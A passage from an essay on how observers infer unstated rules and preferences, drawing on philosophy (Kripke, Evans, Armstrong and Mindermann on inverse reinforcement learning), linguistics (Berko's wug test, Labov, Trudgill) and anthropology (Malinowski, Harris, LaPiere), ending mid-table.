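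Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion was wild and no doubt false. But he argued that if it is false, some fact about the girl must make it false, and the sceptic lets her cite any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic even grants her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind. This makes the challenge more radical than the auditor's problem, because the auditor lacks evidence about a rule that she assumes exists, whereas the sceptic claims that there is no fact about which rule the girl follows.

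The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would shatter if somebody did. The girl was likewise disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her, so what she meant can depend on what she *would* have answered as well as on her past answers. This reply excludes quaddition as defined above, but it has two problems.

One problem is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing reading them. An operation that matches addition for every number she can handle, and gives 5 beyond that, fits both her dispositions and her past answers. A defender can say that she would still give the sum if she had a longer life and a bigger brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a brain stuffed with extra matter would do, and that she might go insane. The defender could instead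 specify that she would carry out her intentions with the larger numbers, but this assumes that she intends to add, which is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without becoming a different sort of thing, while the girl might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

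The other problem is accounting for error. A boy who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19. His teacher says he is adding badly, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other operation and is performing it flawlessly. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that a rested person who meant a quaddition-like operation but answered with the sum would be making a mistake. Counting only answers from normal conditions excludes such mistakes only if "normal" is defined in terms of what the person means.

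Kripke's main objection was that dispositions describe what the girl will say, whereas the fact that she means addition settles what she *ought* to say. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind.

David Lewis offered a reply that does not depend on dispositions. He argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which he called "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and something different with large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics add that people know what they mean by "plus" without first comparing hypotheses for simplicity.

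Some philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke called this move "desperate" because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases. Boghossian replies that Kripke needed to show something wrong with such facts and did not. John McDowell rejects the assumption that starts the regress from "plus" to "count", which is that whatever is in the girl's mind needs interpreting before it can settle which answers are right. Kripke's own solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts the sceptic's point that no fact about the girl determines that she meant addition. On this view, other people may still say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough.

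None of these replies has won general agreement, but the finitude problem is fairly manageable for someone looking for the girl's operative rule. Children learn to add column by column, repeating the same few steps however long the numbers are. To quadd, she would need a further step that checks how big the numbers are. If nothing in her could carry out that check, it is reasonable to say that a procedure for adding causes her answers, though a sceptic can redescribe the procedure too. The error problem is harder. A column procedure without the carrying step explains why the boy says 28, but it does not show whether he is adding badly or doing something else well.

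### One hundred rules or twenty

Even an infinite supply of sentences would not distinguish between Quine's two English grammars. Quine suggested choosing between them by speakers' readiness to make or accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences from it.

He also saw that simplicity would not help. If every rival to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could use the simplest one and say nothing about what speakers have in mind. The claim about speakers' minds matters only when two quite different grammars are about equally manageable.

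*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out and criticises a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1981. Evans imagined a language with 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If one name stands for John and one predicate means "is bald", the sentence that joins them means that John is bald.

A speaker who understands the 100 sentences formed by pairing ten names with ten predicates could have learned a separate rule for each sentence, or a rule for each name and predicate that she combines. Both sets of rules give every sentence the same meaning, so we may not be able to tell from a conversation which she has learned. But Evans understood a disposition as an underlying state that causes behaviour. On this view, she has 100 such states if her rules are separate, each explaining her grasp of one sentence, and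 20 if she combines them, each helping to explain her grasp of ten. We would therefore predict different behaviour in the two cases when she learns, forgets or changes her mind.

| What happens | 100 separate rules | 20 combinable rules |
|---|---|---|
| She learns 19 sentences: one name with all ten predicates, and the other nine names with one of those predicates | She understands those 19 | She understands all 100 |
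| An injury destroys one state | She loses one sentence | She loses the ten sentences that share a word |
| She finds out from one sentence that a predicate means "tall", not "bald" | She reinterprets that sentence | She reinterprets all ten sentences with that predicate |

Evans pointed to learning and loss as evidence, and revision can be used in the same way. Martin Davies developed the idea in 1987. His causal common factors are states that are each involved in understanding all the sentences that share a word.

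All the evidence in the table is still behaviour, but it comes from watching the speaker before and after a change, not just from collecting more of what she says while her abilities are stable. Learning and loss together are much stronger evidence than loss alone. Someone who had memorised all 100 sentences, but stored them in ten groups by name, might also lose ten at once after an injury, but she would not understand 81 sentences that she had never heard.

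Evans did not think these 20 states were beliefs. A rat that has fallen ill after eating something will avoid that food, and casual observers may say it believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes this can avoid the food too, but she can also keep it from her family, serve it to an enemy or take a little each day to build up resistance. The state behind a name only helps the speaker understand sentences containing that name, so in this respect it is more like the rat's aversion. An operative rule can therefore guide someone who has no belief in it, conscious or unconscious.

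Wright accepts that data on learning and loss would be highly significant but doubts that they support as much as Evans wanted. A theorist could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that, for each name, a single state underlies every sentence containing it. Wright asks why that state should then be described as a rule about what the name means. Wright also notices that the combinable theory needs 21 rules, including one for how names and predicates combine, but Evans counts only 20 states. By Evans's definitions, anyone with the right states for names and predicates already combines them correctly, so the combining rule has no state of its own, even though the theory could not give the meaning of any sentence without it.

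These are serious objections to treating each line of a written theory as a description of something in the speaker. They are weaker against the more modest conclusion that her understanding has shared parts and that these correspond to words.

The test also addresses an easier question than Quine's. Quine agreed that speakers have not learned each sentence separately and thought this too obvious to be worth calling a claim. His difficult case is a choice between two grammars that both build sentences from parts but divide the sentences differently. Evans's method could apply there if the two divisions predict different patterns of learning and loss. If they don't, choosing between them would require some other kind of evidence.

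### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

Suppose the auditor establishes that the loan officer keeps rejecting people from the east side who would have repaid. She may be trying to make money for the bank and misjudging the risk, or she may be trying to keep those people out and succeeding. The same problem arose with the boy who forgets to carry, who may be adding badly or following a different rule correctly, but the loan officer's case doesn't involve infinitely many numbers.

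Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can settle such questions by itself. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do, so that a machine can pursue it.

In their model, a *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent wants it. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the agent's biases and blunders. An explanation of the agent is a pair of a planner and a reward, and it fits the behaviour if

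p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely. In the officer's case, this includes knowing what she would do after seeing figures showing that people in the east repay their loans.

Any reward whatsoever then fits. For any R, one can invent a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. This sounds like a cheat, but there is a more troubling construction. For any planner p, define an opposite planner, −p, that treats every reward as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the opposite reward:

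(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

An officer who wants to make money and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to lose money but is bad enough at it to make the same choices.

Simplicity gives an observer little reason to reject the second story, however absurd it seems, if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a reasonable explanation into its opposite adds only two minus signs, so the program is barely longer. Lewis had a stronger argument from simplicity against quaddition, because he could point to its extra clause.

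Simplicity also favours explanations that nobody would accept. For example, the officer might want, at each moment, exactly what she then does, or she might want the opposite and fail every time, or she might want nothing and simply behave this way. Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and these contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible.

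A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Their other results hold for any reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Considering how long the program runs does not favour the realistic account either.

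*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. But when two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, the choice between them matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help that person. An assistant that has the officer's goals backwards could predict her behaviour perfectly, yet its attempts to help would harm her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under some possible reward.

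They also give an example with a single decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

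If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which rule she follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Telling them apart this way assumes that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

Even knowing an agent's full program is not always enough to tell what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal presentation of the same argument, describes an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider gives a signal, then keep pressing a second button until the next signal, when it switches back. The agent might want to press the first button, and the signal might act like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, and the signal might free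 it from tiresome obligations. Or the signal might change what it enjoys.

One reader objected that it makes no sense to ask what a button-pressing agent values, just as nobody asks about the values of a retractable pen that stops writing when someone presses its button. The reader thought that talk of rewards suits a system that predicts the results of its actions and picks the action that scores best, as a chess computer does. This seems right about the button-pressing agent, but it is less reassuring about people, whose behaviour probably mixes goals, habits and reactions in ways that nobody has fully separated.

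### Assumptions that make inference possible

People often correctly infer what others want, so they must rely on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as acting sensibly and which goals are likely.

The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, which holds that people tend to choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. Morris and colleagues' formula for choosing between two homes has this form. The chooser in their example picked Home A about 72% of the time. If we reverse the signs of her weights and of β, which measures her consistency, the probability is still 72%. The reversed values would describe someone who dislikes space and good kitchens but keeps choosing them by mistake. No set of choices could rule this person out, because the two minus signs always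 cancel. The researchers' conclusion that people *like* large homes therefore depends on assuming that β is positive. That assumption is surely correct, but it does not come from the choices.

Assuming noisy rationality leads to errors when an agent's mistakes follow a pattern. If someone with toothache puts off going to the dentist for a year, an observer who expects only random slips will conclude that she prefers toothache to treatment. Researchers have built particular biases into their models, such as planning only a short way ahead, and estimated people's biases and preferences together. This works to the extent that they have chosen the right biases. Another method starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

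A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested assuming only that the agent learns. A toddler who sees a cupcake and a cricket might put the cricket in his mouth and cry. One trial shows very little. But if by the fiftieth he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, an observer who assumes that learners move towards what they prefer can conclude that he prefers the cupcake. As with Evans's speaker, she learns this from how the behaviour changes. She can then start to treat crying and smiling as evidence about other choices.

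An observer who asks the loan officer what she wants still needs an assumption. Her answer is also behaviour, and someone with the opposite goal who always misdescribed it would give the same answer. The answer becomes evidence about her goal if the observer assumes that she has some idea of what she wants and usually reports it truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann hesitate to rely on people's own assessments, partly because changing the order of the questions can change what they say they value.

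## How linguists find rules that speakers cannot state

English speakers asked how to make a noun plural will usually say "add an s". This is mostly right for spelling, but it does not describe what they say aloud. "Cats" ends in an s sound, "dogs" ends in a z sound, and "horses" gains an extra syllable. Speakers get this right without thinking about it, even with words they have just heard for the first time. Linguistic Discovery's *The Wug Test* points out that English spelling often obscures such rules, which native speakers know only subconsciously.

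The spoken ending depends on the last sound of the singular.

| Last sound of the singular | Ending | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| s, z, sh, ch, the j sound in "judge" or the zh sound that some people use in "garage" | əz (a short vowel, then z) | horses, watches |
| p, t, k, f or the th in "moth" | s | cats, hops |
| Any other consonant, or a vowel | z | dogs, bids, bees |

The choice between s and z depends on voicing. The vocal cords vibrate during z, b, d and g but not during s, p, t and k, as anyone can check with a finger on the throat. Speakers add z after a voiced sound and s after an unvoiced one. If the word ends in a hissing sound, they put a vowel before the ending.

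### Wugs and gutches

A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch" must have formed it some other way. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) used invented words to test whether children had learned a rule or only memorised words. Berko showed children a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two of the creatures and had them finish the sentence "There are two…". The children were 61 first-graders and a smaller group of preschoolers, aged four to seven. Twelve adults, all college graduates, supplied the correct answers.

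Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs", and between 79% and 86% gave the right plurals of "lun", "tor", "heaf" and "kra". But only 36% said "tasses" or "gutches", 31% said "kazhes" and 28% said "nizzes", even though 91% could say the real word "glasses". Most of the others repeated the singular, often with great conviction, as in "one tass, two tass".

Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults, which was to add s or z unless the word already ended in a hissing sound, and in that case to leave it alone. The children's conviction is important to this argument because children who got "kra" or "lun" wrong also repeated the singular, so repetition alone could mean that a child did not know what to do.

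Berko explained why the well-known plural "wugs" is relatively weak evidence that children know which sound to add. English does not allow an s sound directly after a g in the same syllable, so a child who knows only that plurals end in a hissing sound will automatically say z after "wug". Words ending in a vowel, l, n or r are a better test because English allows both sounds after them, as in "hens" and "hence". No child added an s sound to "lun" or "kra".

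The child's rule might therefore be "add z", and a general habit of English pronunciation would turn the z into s after an unvoiced sound. Or it might be "add s after unvoiced sounds and z after the rest". Both rules produce the same plurals. Berko preferred the shorter one because speakers need the pronunciation habit anyway. She wished she could ask a child, "how do you make the plural?"

Asking speakers for the rule might not have helped much. Berko mentions that many adults feel they are adding a d in "stopped", although the word ends in a t sound. They might be sensing an underlying d that they pronounce as t, or remembering the spelling.

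Her experiment did produce some evidence about whether children use one internal rule or several. The plural, the possessive and the verb ending in "he watches" all follow the table above, so a linguist could write one rule for all three. Yet 49% of the children correctly described a hat belonging to a niz, and 48% said that a man who knows how to naz "nazzes", while only 28% produced "two nizzes". If a single internal state supplied all three endings, as in Gareth Evans's account of shared states, the children should have found them about equally hard.

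### Using, judging and explaining

Speakers can provide evidence about a rule by using sentences, by judging whether a sentence is acceptable, or by explaining why they speak as they do. These kinds of evidence can differ greatly in quality. Berko also asked the children why certain compound words have the names they have, and only 13% of the answers took account of both parts of the word. A typical answer was that a blackboard is called that because you write on it. One child explained Friday as the day for fried fish. Another thought a handkerchief is called that because you hold it in your hand and go "kerchoo", and one of the college graduates gave the same explanation.

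These people used the words correctly, so their answers show that someone can do so while holding almost any theory about a word. The answers do not show that people would explain the plural equally badly, because Berko was asking about the origins of words rather than rules of grammar.

Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) made it a principle of linguistics that knowing a language is separate from being able to explain it. Chomsky held that every speaker has mastered a *generative grammar*, an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence. Speakers may be unaware of these rules, or even unable to become aware of them, and what they say about their knowledge may be wrong. A grammar should therefore describe "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge". Chomsky compared a grammar to a theory of vision, which has to explain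 what people see rather than their opinions about how they see it, although what they say can still be compelling evidence.

Chomsky also denied that a grammar describes the steps by which someone produces or understands a sentence. This makes it harder to say in what sense speakers follow its rules. A child who adds in columns carries out the steps of that method, but a grammar in Chomsky's sense describes knowledge that some other, unspecified procedure uses.

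Linguists rely much more on speakers' judgments than on their explanations, but judgments also need interpreting. Chomsky distinguished *acceptable* sentences, which are natural and easy to understand, from *grammatical* ones, which the rules allow. Hardly anyone would say "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up", yet English allows "up" to follow the object, as in "I called him up". On Chomsky's account, the long sentence is grammatical but unacceptable for other reasons, such as the limits of memory. A sentence can also seem odd because of its meaning. Quine cites "This stone is thinking about Vienna", which speakers would find bizarre but grammarians have traditionally accepted.

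So linguists have to decide which rejections are due to grammar, and they often rely on their own judgments of the sentences. Chomsky explicitly counted linguists' introspective reports as evidence. Critics worry that a linguist who invented both a theory and the sentence that tests it knows which judgment would support the theory.

Large replications have made this worry less serious, at least for English. Sprouse and Almeida (2012) tested all 469 judgments about American English in a popular syntax textbook on 440 people without training in linguistics, and at least 98% held up. A textbook might contain only the clearest cases, so Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested a random sample of contrasts from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. About 95% of these held up, with a margin of error of around five percentage points. These findings are less reassuring about languages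 with few linguists to notice a mistake, and they concern only the judgments, not the rules that linguists propose to explain them.

### Asking the natives

Agreement among speakers shows that they share something, but it may not be clear what. Quine objected to asking speakers which of two equivalent grammars is theirs. The linguist has no test yet for "the real parts of this sentence", he argued, and so cannot say what the question means. If the linguist uses the speakers' answers as the test, the reasoning becomes what Quine called an "oddly warped circle".

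Quine thought the difficulty would remain even if the answers agreed. He compared it to the work of the psychologist Smith Stevens, who asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another and found that their answers tracked the physical volume in a regular way. People might have been trying to estimate the physical volume and all making the same error. They might have had the same experiences and meant the same thing by "twice as loud". Or their experiences and meanings might both have differed, in ways that cancelled out. Quine found such regularities instructive but could not say which explanation was correct.

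An experiment in Geneva avoided the circle by not using the disputed word, "analytic". Analytic sentences are supposed to be true because of their meaning alone, like "bachelors are unmarried". The researchers drew up several untitled lists of sentences, one containing only sentences they considered analytic, and asked people to sort new sentences into the lists. People who sensed a similarity among analytic sentences could have shown it without knowing the term, but by Quine's account the results were at best indecisive.

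Berko's test avoids the circle in the same way. The children she tested did not need to know the word "plural" or have a view about which grammar was theirs. Judgments of acceptability fall between this kind of test and asking speakers which grammar they follow. "Does this sound right to you?" is an ordinary question, and Quine accepted that a tendency to find some sentences bizarre is a sense of grammar "of a sort". But he doubted that this sense is fine enough to favour one of two grammars that allow the same sentences.

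### Speakers who mishear themselves

People can be wrong about what they have just said, as well as about the rule behind their speech. Berko once misread a card and told a child that a bell "rang". When she asked him what the bell had done, he said, "It ringed." She corrected him, and he replied that this was what he had said. But when she asked him to repeat it, he said "ringed" again.

Adults make similar mistakes about their accents. *Self-evaluation and linguistic security* (Labov, 2006) describes research that Labov first published in 1966, in which New Yorkers reported how they pronounced five features of the local accent. Their reports bore little relation to how they spoke. For example, New Yorkers considered it correct to pronounce the r in words such as "car", but often dropped it. Of the people who usually dropped it, 62% said that they normally pronounced it.

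The opposite error was probably rare. Labov counted people as r-users if they pronounced more than 30% of their r's in formal speech, and 21% of these users said that they normally left the r's out. But a user who pronounces only 40% of her r's is right to say that she normally leaves them out.

Labov thought that people who misreported their own speech did so honestly, because they heard themselves saying the form they were aiming at. If so, their answers are good evidence of the rule they endorse, but not of the rule that guides their speech.

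In *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English*, Trudgill found that people in Norwich, England, misreported their own pronunciation in both directions. He surveyed a random sample of 60 residents in 1968, and half of them took a self-evaluation test. He read out words in two or more pronunciations, and they marked the one closest to how they normally said the word. He then compared their answers with recordings of their casual speech.

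| Word containing the sound | Men claiming a more standard form than they used | Men claiming a less standard form | Women claiming a more standard form | Women claiming a less standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tune | 0% | 6% | 29% | 7% |
| ear | 22% | 50% | 68% | 14% |
| road | 12% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
| gate | 22% | 28% | 43% | 0% |

Women tended to report a more standard accent than they had, and men a less standard one. Trudgill attributed this to the *covert prestige* that working-class speech had for men, who associated it with toughness and belonging but did not openly praise it. People in Norwich said things like "I talk horrible", but when pressed, many admitted that they might not really want to change, and that their friends and family would think them foolish, arrogant or disloyal if they did. Middle-class men misreported their speech in much the same way as working-class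 men.

Only about 30 people took the test, so the figures for each sex come from very few people, and Trudgill used only a few words to represent each sound. But careless answers would not easily produce this pattern. Men generally used the local forms more than women did, and someone who uses the local form can only err towards the standard one. If people had marked pronunciations at random, men, more than women, should have overstated how standard their speech was.

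Trudgill could not tell whether the men believed they used the local forms or only claimed to. Either way, a survey that relied on self-report would have exaggerated the difference between men's and women's speech in Norwich, because men tended to overstate their use of local forms and women their use of standard ones.

### Learners who can say what they learned

Learners in laboratory studies often describe the rules they follow more accurately than people in New York and Norwich described their own accents, especially when the learners found the rules by looking for them.

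*Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (Moreton and Pertsova, 2024) reports five online experiments in which 671 people learned patterns in invented words. Moreton and Pertsova wanted to distinguish *explicit* learning, in which people consciously test one possible rule after another, from *implicit* learning, in which they gradually develop a feel for what sounds right.

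In the first experiment, 137 people learned which words of an invented language had a particular gender, such as feminine. The gender depended on a single property, such as whether a word had two syllables or three. Some participants heard only words of one gender. Others chose between two words, heard a bell when they were right, and knew there was a systematic difference to find. Everyone then chose between the words in new pairs and described how they chose.

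The researchers expected some properties to be easy to put into words and others to be hard, but they often guessed wrong. These are the proportions of people looking for a rule who stated one that was at least roughly correct:

| Property that determined the gender | Expected to be | Stated a roughly correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three syllables | easy | 59% |
| Stress on the first or second syllable | easy | 62% |
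| Consonants all the same or all different | easy | 21% |
| Vowel made at the front or back of the mouth | hard | 29% |
| Consonants like f and s, or like p and t | hard | 56% |
| Consonants made with the lips, or with the tongue behind the teeth | hard | 62% |

Many people stated the "hard" consonant rules by listing letters, although they had only heard the words. Others invented terms, such as "harsher" consonants for p, d and t. Knowing how to spell can evidently help people state a rule about sounds, though it can also mislead them, as when they describe the English plural rule as "add an s".

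Across the five experiments, people's reports of how they had learned correlated with objective signs of explicit or implicit learning. A longer draft of *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (2020) covers nine experiments. In eight of them, people who stated a more accurate rule also did better on new words, though in one of the eight this held for only one training group.

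That does not prove that the stated rule guided their choices. Someone who chose by feel could have looked back over her answers and worked out what they had in common. If people had found a rule and then applied it, their performance should have jumped when they found it. The draft reports such jumps, among people who stated the correct rule, in only three of the nine experiments.

Some people learn a pattern without being able to state it. *In Support of Phonological Bias in Implicit Learning*, by Pertsova and Becker, reports experiments in which adults and children learned to choose between different forms of a word or ending, as English speakers do when they form plurals. Learners who could not state a correct rule afterwards still did better than chance when the choice depended on sound, but not when it depended on meaning. A few may have had a partly correct rule in mind and not mentioned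 it. Otherwise, their success with sound is what we would expect if they were guided by a tacit rule, or by many small cues that add up to one.

In *Neural Tracking of Implicit vs Explicit Phonotactic Learning* (2019), implicit and explicit learners both learned a pattern involving sounds that were not next to each other, and the explicit learners did much better. But only the implicit learners showed a change in the P3, an electrical brain response, when a word broke the rule. The researchers took this to mean that the two groups had encoded the rule differently.

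Adults solving a puzzle online are in a different position from children learning their first language, and Moreton and Pertsova warn against assuming that all laboratory learners use the implicit process that linguists usually want to study. A participant's ability to state her rule after an hour's practice is therefore not evidence that native speakers could state theirs.

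## How anthropologists separate what people say from what they do

New Yorkers who dropped their r's often said they spoke with the accent they were aiming for. Anthropologists find the same mismatch between what people say and do when they study whole ways of life. A fieldworker can ask who may marry whom, or what happens to a thief, and get clear, confident answers. Bronislaw Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War, complained that his colleagues wrote up such answers as descriptions of behaviour, a practice he called "hearsay anthropology".

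### A rule that Trobriand Islanders stated and often broke

Every Trobriander inherited membership in one of four clans from their mother. A man called all the women of his clan "sister", and the rule of *exogamy* forbade him to marry or sleep with any of them. In *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926), Malinowski reports that islanders expressed horror at the idea of breaking this rule. They said doing so could cause sores, disease and even death.

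A few months into Malinowski's fieldwork, a youth of about sixteen named Kima'i died in a nearby village. People told Malinowski that he had fallen from a palm tree. At the funeral Malinowski found that another youth had been badly wounded and that two villages were on hostile terms, but he was busy recording the ceremony and attached no importance to this. He learned only much later that Kima'i had killed himself. Kima'i had been having an affair with his mother's sister's daughter, who belonged to his clan. People knew and disapproved, but they did nothing until the girl's rejected suitor accused Kima'i of incest in front of the whole community. The next morning Kima'i gave his reasons in a speech, hinted at who had driven him to suicide, and killed himself.

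Malinowski then inquired further and found that affairs within the clan were fairly common. If a couple was discreet, people gossiped but left them alone. How seriously people took an affair also depended on how closely the couple were related. Sex with a sister was almost unthinkable, though it happened, and sex with a first cousin on the mother's side was very serious. Sex with a distant clanswoman was a minor offence, and most of Malinowski's informants boasted of having committed either this offence or adultery. Marriage within the clan was much rarer, and he knew of only two or three cases. To prevent the sores and disease, islanders had spells and rites that they considered practically infallible.

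What Malinowski describes therefore fits the rule "never sleep with close kin, be discreet with distant clanswomen and marry neither" better than the flat ban that people stated. The evidence for this rule has gaps, though. Malinowski gives no count of the affairs. Boasts are also self-reports, and a man who finds a forbidden affair glamorous may invent one, much as some men in Norwich claimed a rougher accent than they had. Kima'i's death is ambiguous too, because other islanders in the book killed themselves after insults or accusations of adultery that had nothing to do with clans. In the similar case of a girl named Bomawaku, Malinowski thought the public insult was the real cause.

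Living there did not protect him from error either. He saw the funeral and the wounded youth himself, but he could hardly have worked out what they meant unless somebody told him.

Malinowski thought the answers were misleading because an islander who is asked what he would do "answers what he should do", since he loses nothing by reciting the ideal. The islanders likewise said that a man's kin had to avenge him if an outsider killed him, but in practice the kin felt bound to do so only if the victim was an adult of some importance, and even then they could accept a payment instead.

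Some of Malinowski's Melanesian friends faced the same problem when they judged Europeans. They had heard missionaries preach brotherly love and officials forbid killing, and then they heard about the First World War. They concluded that the white man was a tremendous liar, but could not decide whether he was lying about his morals or about the number of dead.

### Why male calves died in Kerala

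The American anthropologist Marvin Harris used a case from southern India to illustrate the difference between *emic* and *etic* descriptions in *Cultural Materialism* (1979). An emic description is one the people described would accept as their own. An etic description uses the observer's categories, whether or not those people would agree with it. *Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, published by Oxford University Press España, retells the case for school philosophy classes. Farmers in the Trivandrum district of Kerala insisted they would never deliberately shorten an animal's life by killing or starving it, in line with the Hindu ban on slaughtering cattle.

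Harris reported that male calves in Kerala died almost twice as often as females. Among cattle under a year old, there were 67 males for every 100 females. The farmers knew that more males died and said that males were weaker and fell ill more often. They had little use for oxen, and Harris inferred that they were following an unstated rule, roughly "let male calves starve when feed is scarce".

The sex ratio alone can't establish this, because farmers might have sold the males. Seminar's *Bovine politics* points out that wherever people raise animals for meat, they keep the females for breeding and send the males to slaughter. A dairy farmer quoted in Village Square's *The unsuitable boy of India's cattle economy* says that half of newborn male calves "naturally die" within six months and that he sells the survivors for 500 to 600 rupees each. Sales would leave a herd short of males even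 if nobody starved any, but they would not raise the death rate. Harris's mortality figure is therefore more useful than his ratio, provided that farmers did not report calves they had sold to a butcher as dead.

If males were naturally weaker, as the farmers said, there should be a shortage of them everywhere. But Harris pointed out that in Uttar Pradesh, a northern state where farmers needed oxen for ploughing, there were more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows. This is strong evidence that natural weakness isn't the whole explanation. However, those were adult animals, whose numbers also depend on buying and selling, so it would be better to compare how many calves of each sex die in the two states.

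A third possibility is that farmers feed their most useful animals first and have no policy about males. When feed is short, this leads to the same calf deaths as Harris's rule. One test would be to give a farmer free fodder that he can use only for his male calves. He should use it if he had only been rationing, but he might not bother if he wanted to be rid of them.

The most telling evidence in Harris's account comes from the farmers themselves. When he pressed them about why male calves were sickly, some suggested that the males ate less, and some explained that they let the males stay at the mother's teats for only a few seconds. They described their behaviour accurately but denied that it amounted to starving a calf. The way farmers treated the males probably helped to kill them. It is less clear that "let the males starve" was a rule that guided anyone, rather than Harris's summary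 of many small decisions about milk.

### A letter and a visit

Between 1930 and 1932, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong and open. They visited 184 restaurants and cafés and 67 hotels, campsites and guest houses. Only one of the 251 places, a campsite, turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere sent the owners a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?"

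Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. At least 117 of those that said no had therefore already served the couple. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, reports that LaPiere also put the question to places that he and the couple had not visited. Of the 128 that replied, 113 said no, 14 were unsure and one said yes. The visits had apparently made little difference to the answers.

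According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, critics have objected that the letter and the visit measured different things, although many people have taken the results as proof that attitudes don't predict behaviour. An owner or manager probably answered the letter, whereas a waiter or desk clerk had dealt with the guests. The letter mentioned only "members of the Chinese race", but the staff had met a charming, well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white American with them. His presence can't fully explain why the couple got service, because they got it on 31 occasions without him. It is also harder to be rude to someone in person than by post.

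An owner could make an exception for these two guests and still have a policy of refusing Chinese guests. To find out whether the owner ever applied the policy, LaPiere would have needed to send other guests, such as a Chinese labourer travelling alone. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere never meant to contrast attitudes with behaviour. For him an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, and the gap he found was between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, likewise insists that researchers can infer attitudes only from behaviour. Filling in a questionnaire is also behaviour, but the situation is very different from dealing with guests at a hotel desk.

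Later research supports the critics' view that questions should be specific. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked married women about birth control and then recorded whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Use of the pill had almost no correlation with their attitude to birth control in general (*r* = 0.08), a stronger correlation with their attitude to the pill (*r* = 0.32), and the strongest with their attitude to using it during those two years (*r* = 0.57).

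Even detailed questions can produce misleading answers, however. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) describes a study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian in which employers heard a description of a black applicant with a criminal record and said whether they would be willing to hire him. Their answers implied that such a man would have a 61.7% chance of a call back, but when men like him actually applied, the figure was 14.7%. Some of that difference may be due to competition, since an employer can be willing to hire a man and still prefer somebody else. LaPiere's owners claimed to discriminate more than they had, whereas these employers claimed to discriminate less, so researchers cannot correct for the gap by always adjusting answers in the same direction.

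### Memories that drift towards the norm

Informants can also be wrong about plain facts. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed studies that checked people's reports against records or direct observation.

| What people reported | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
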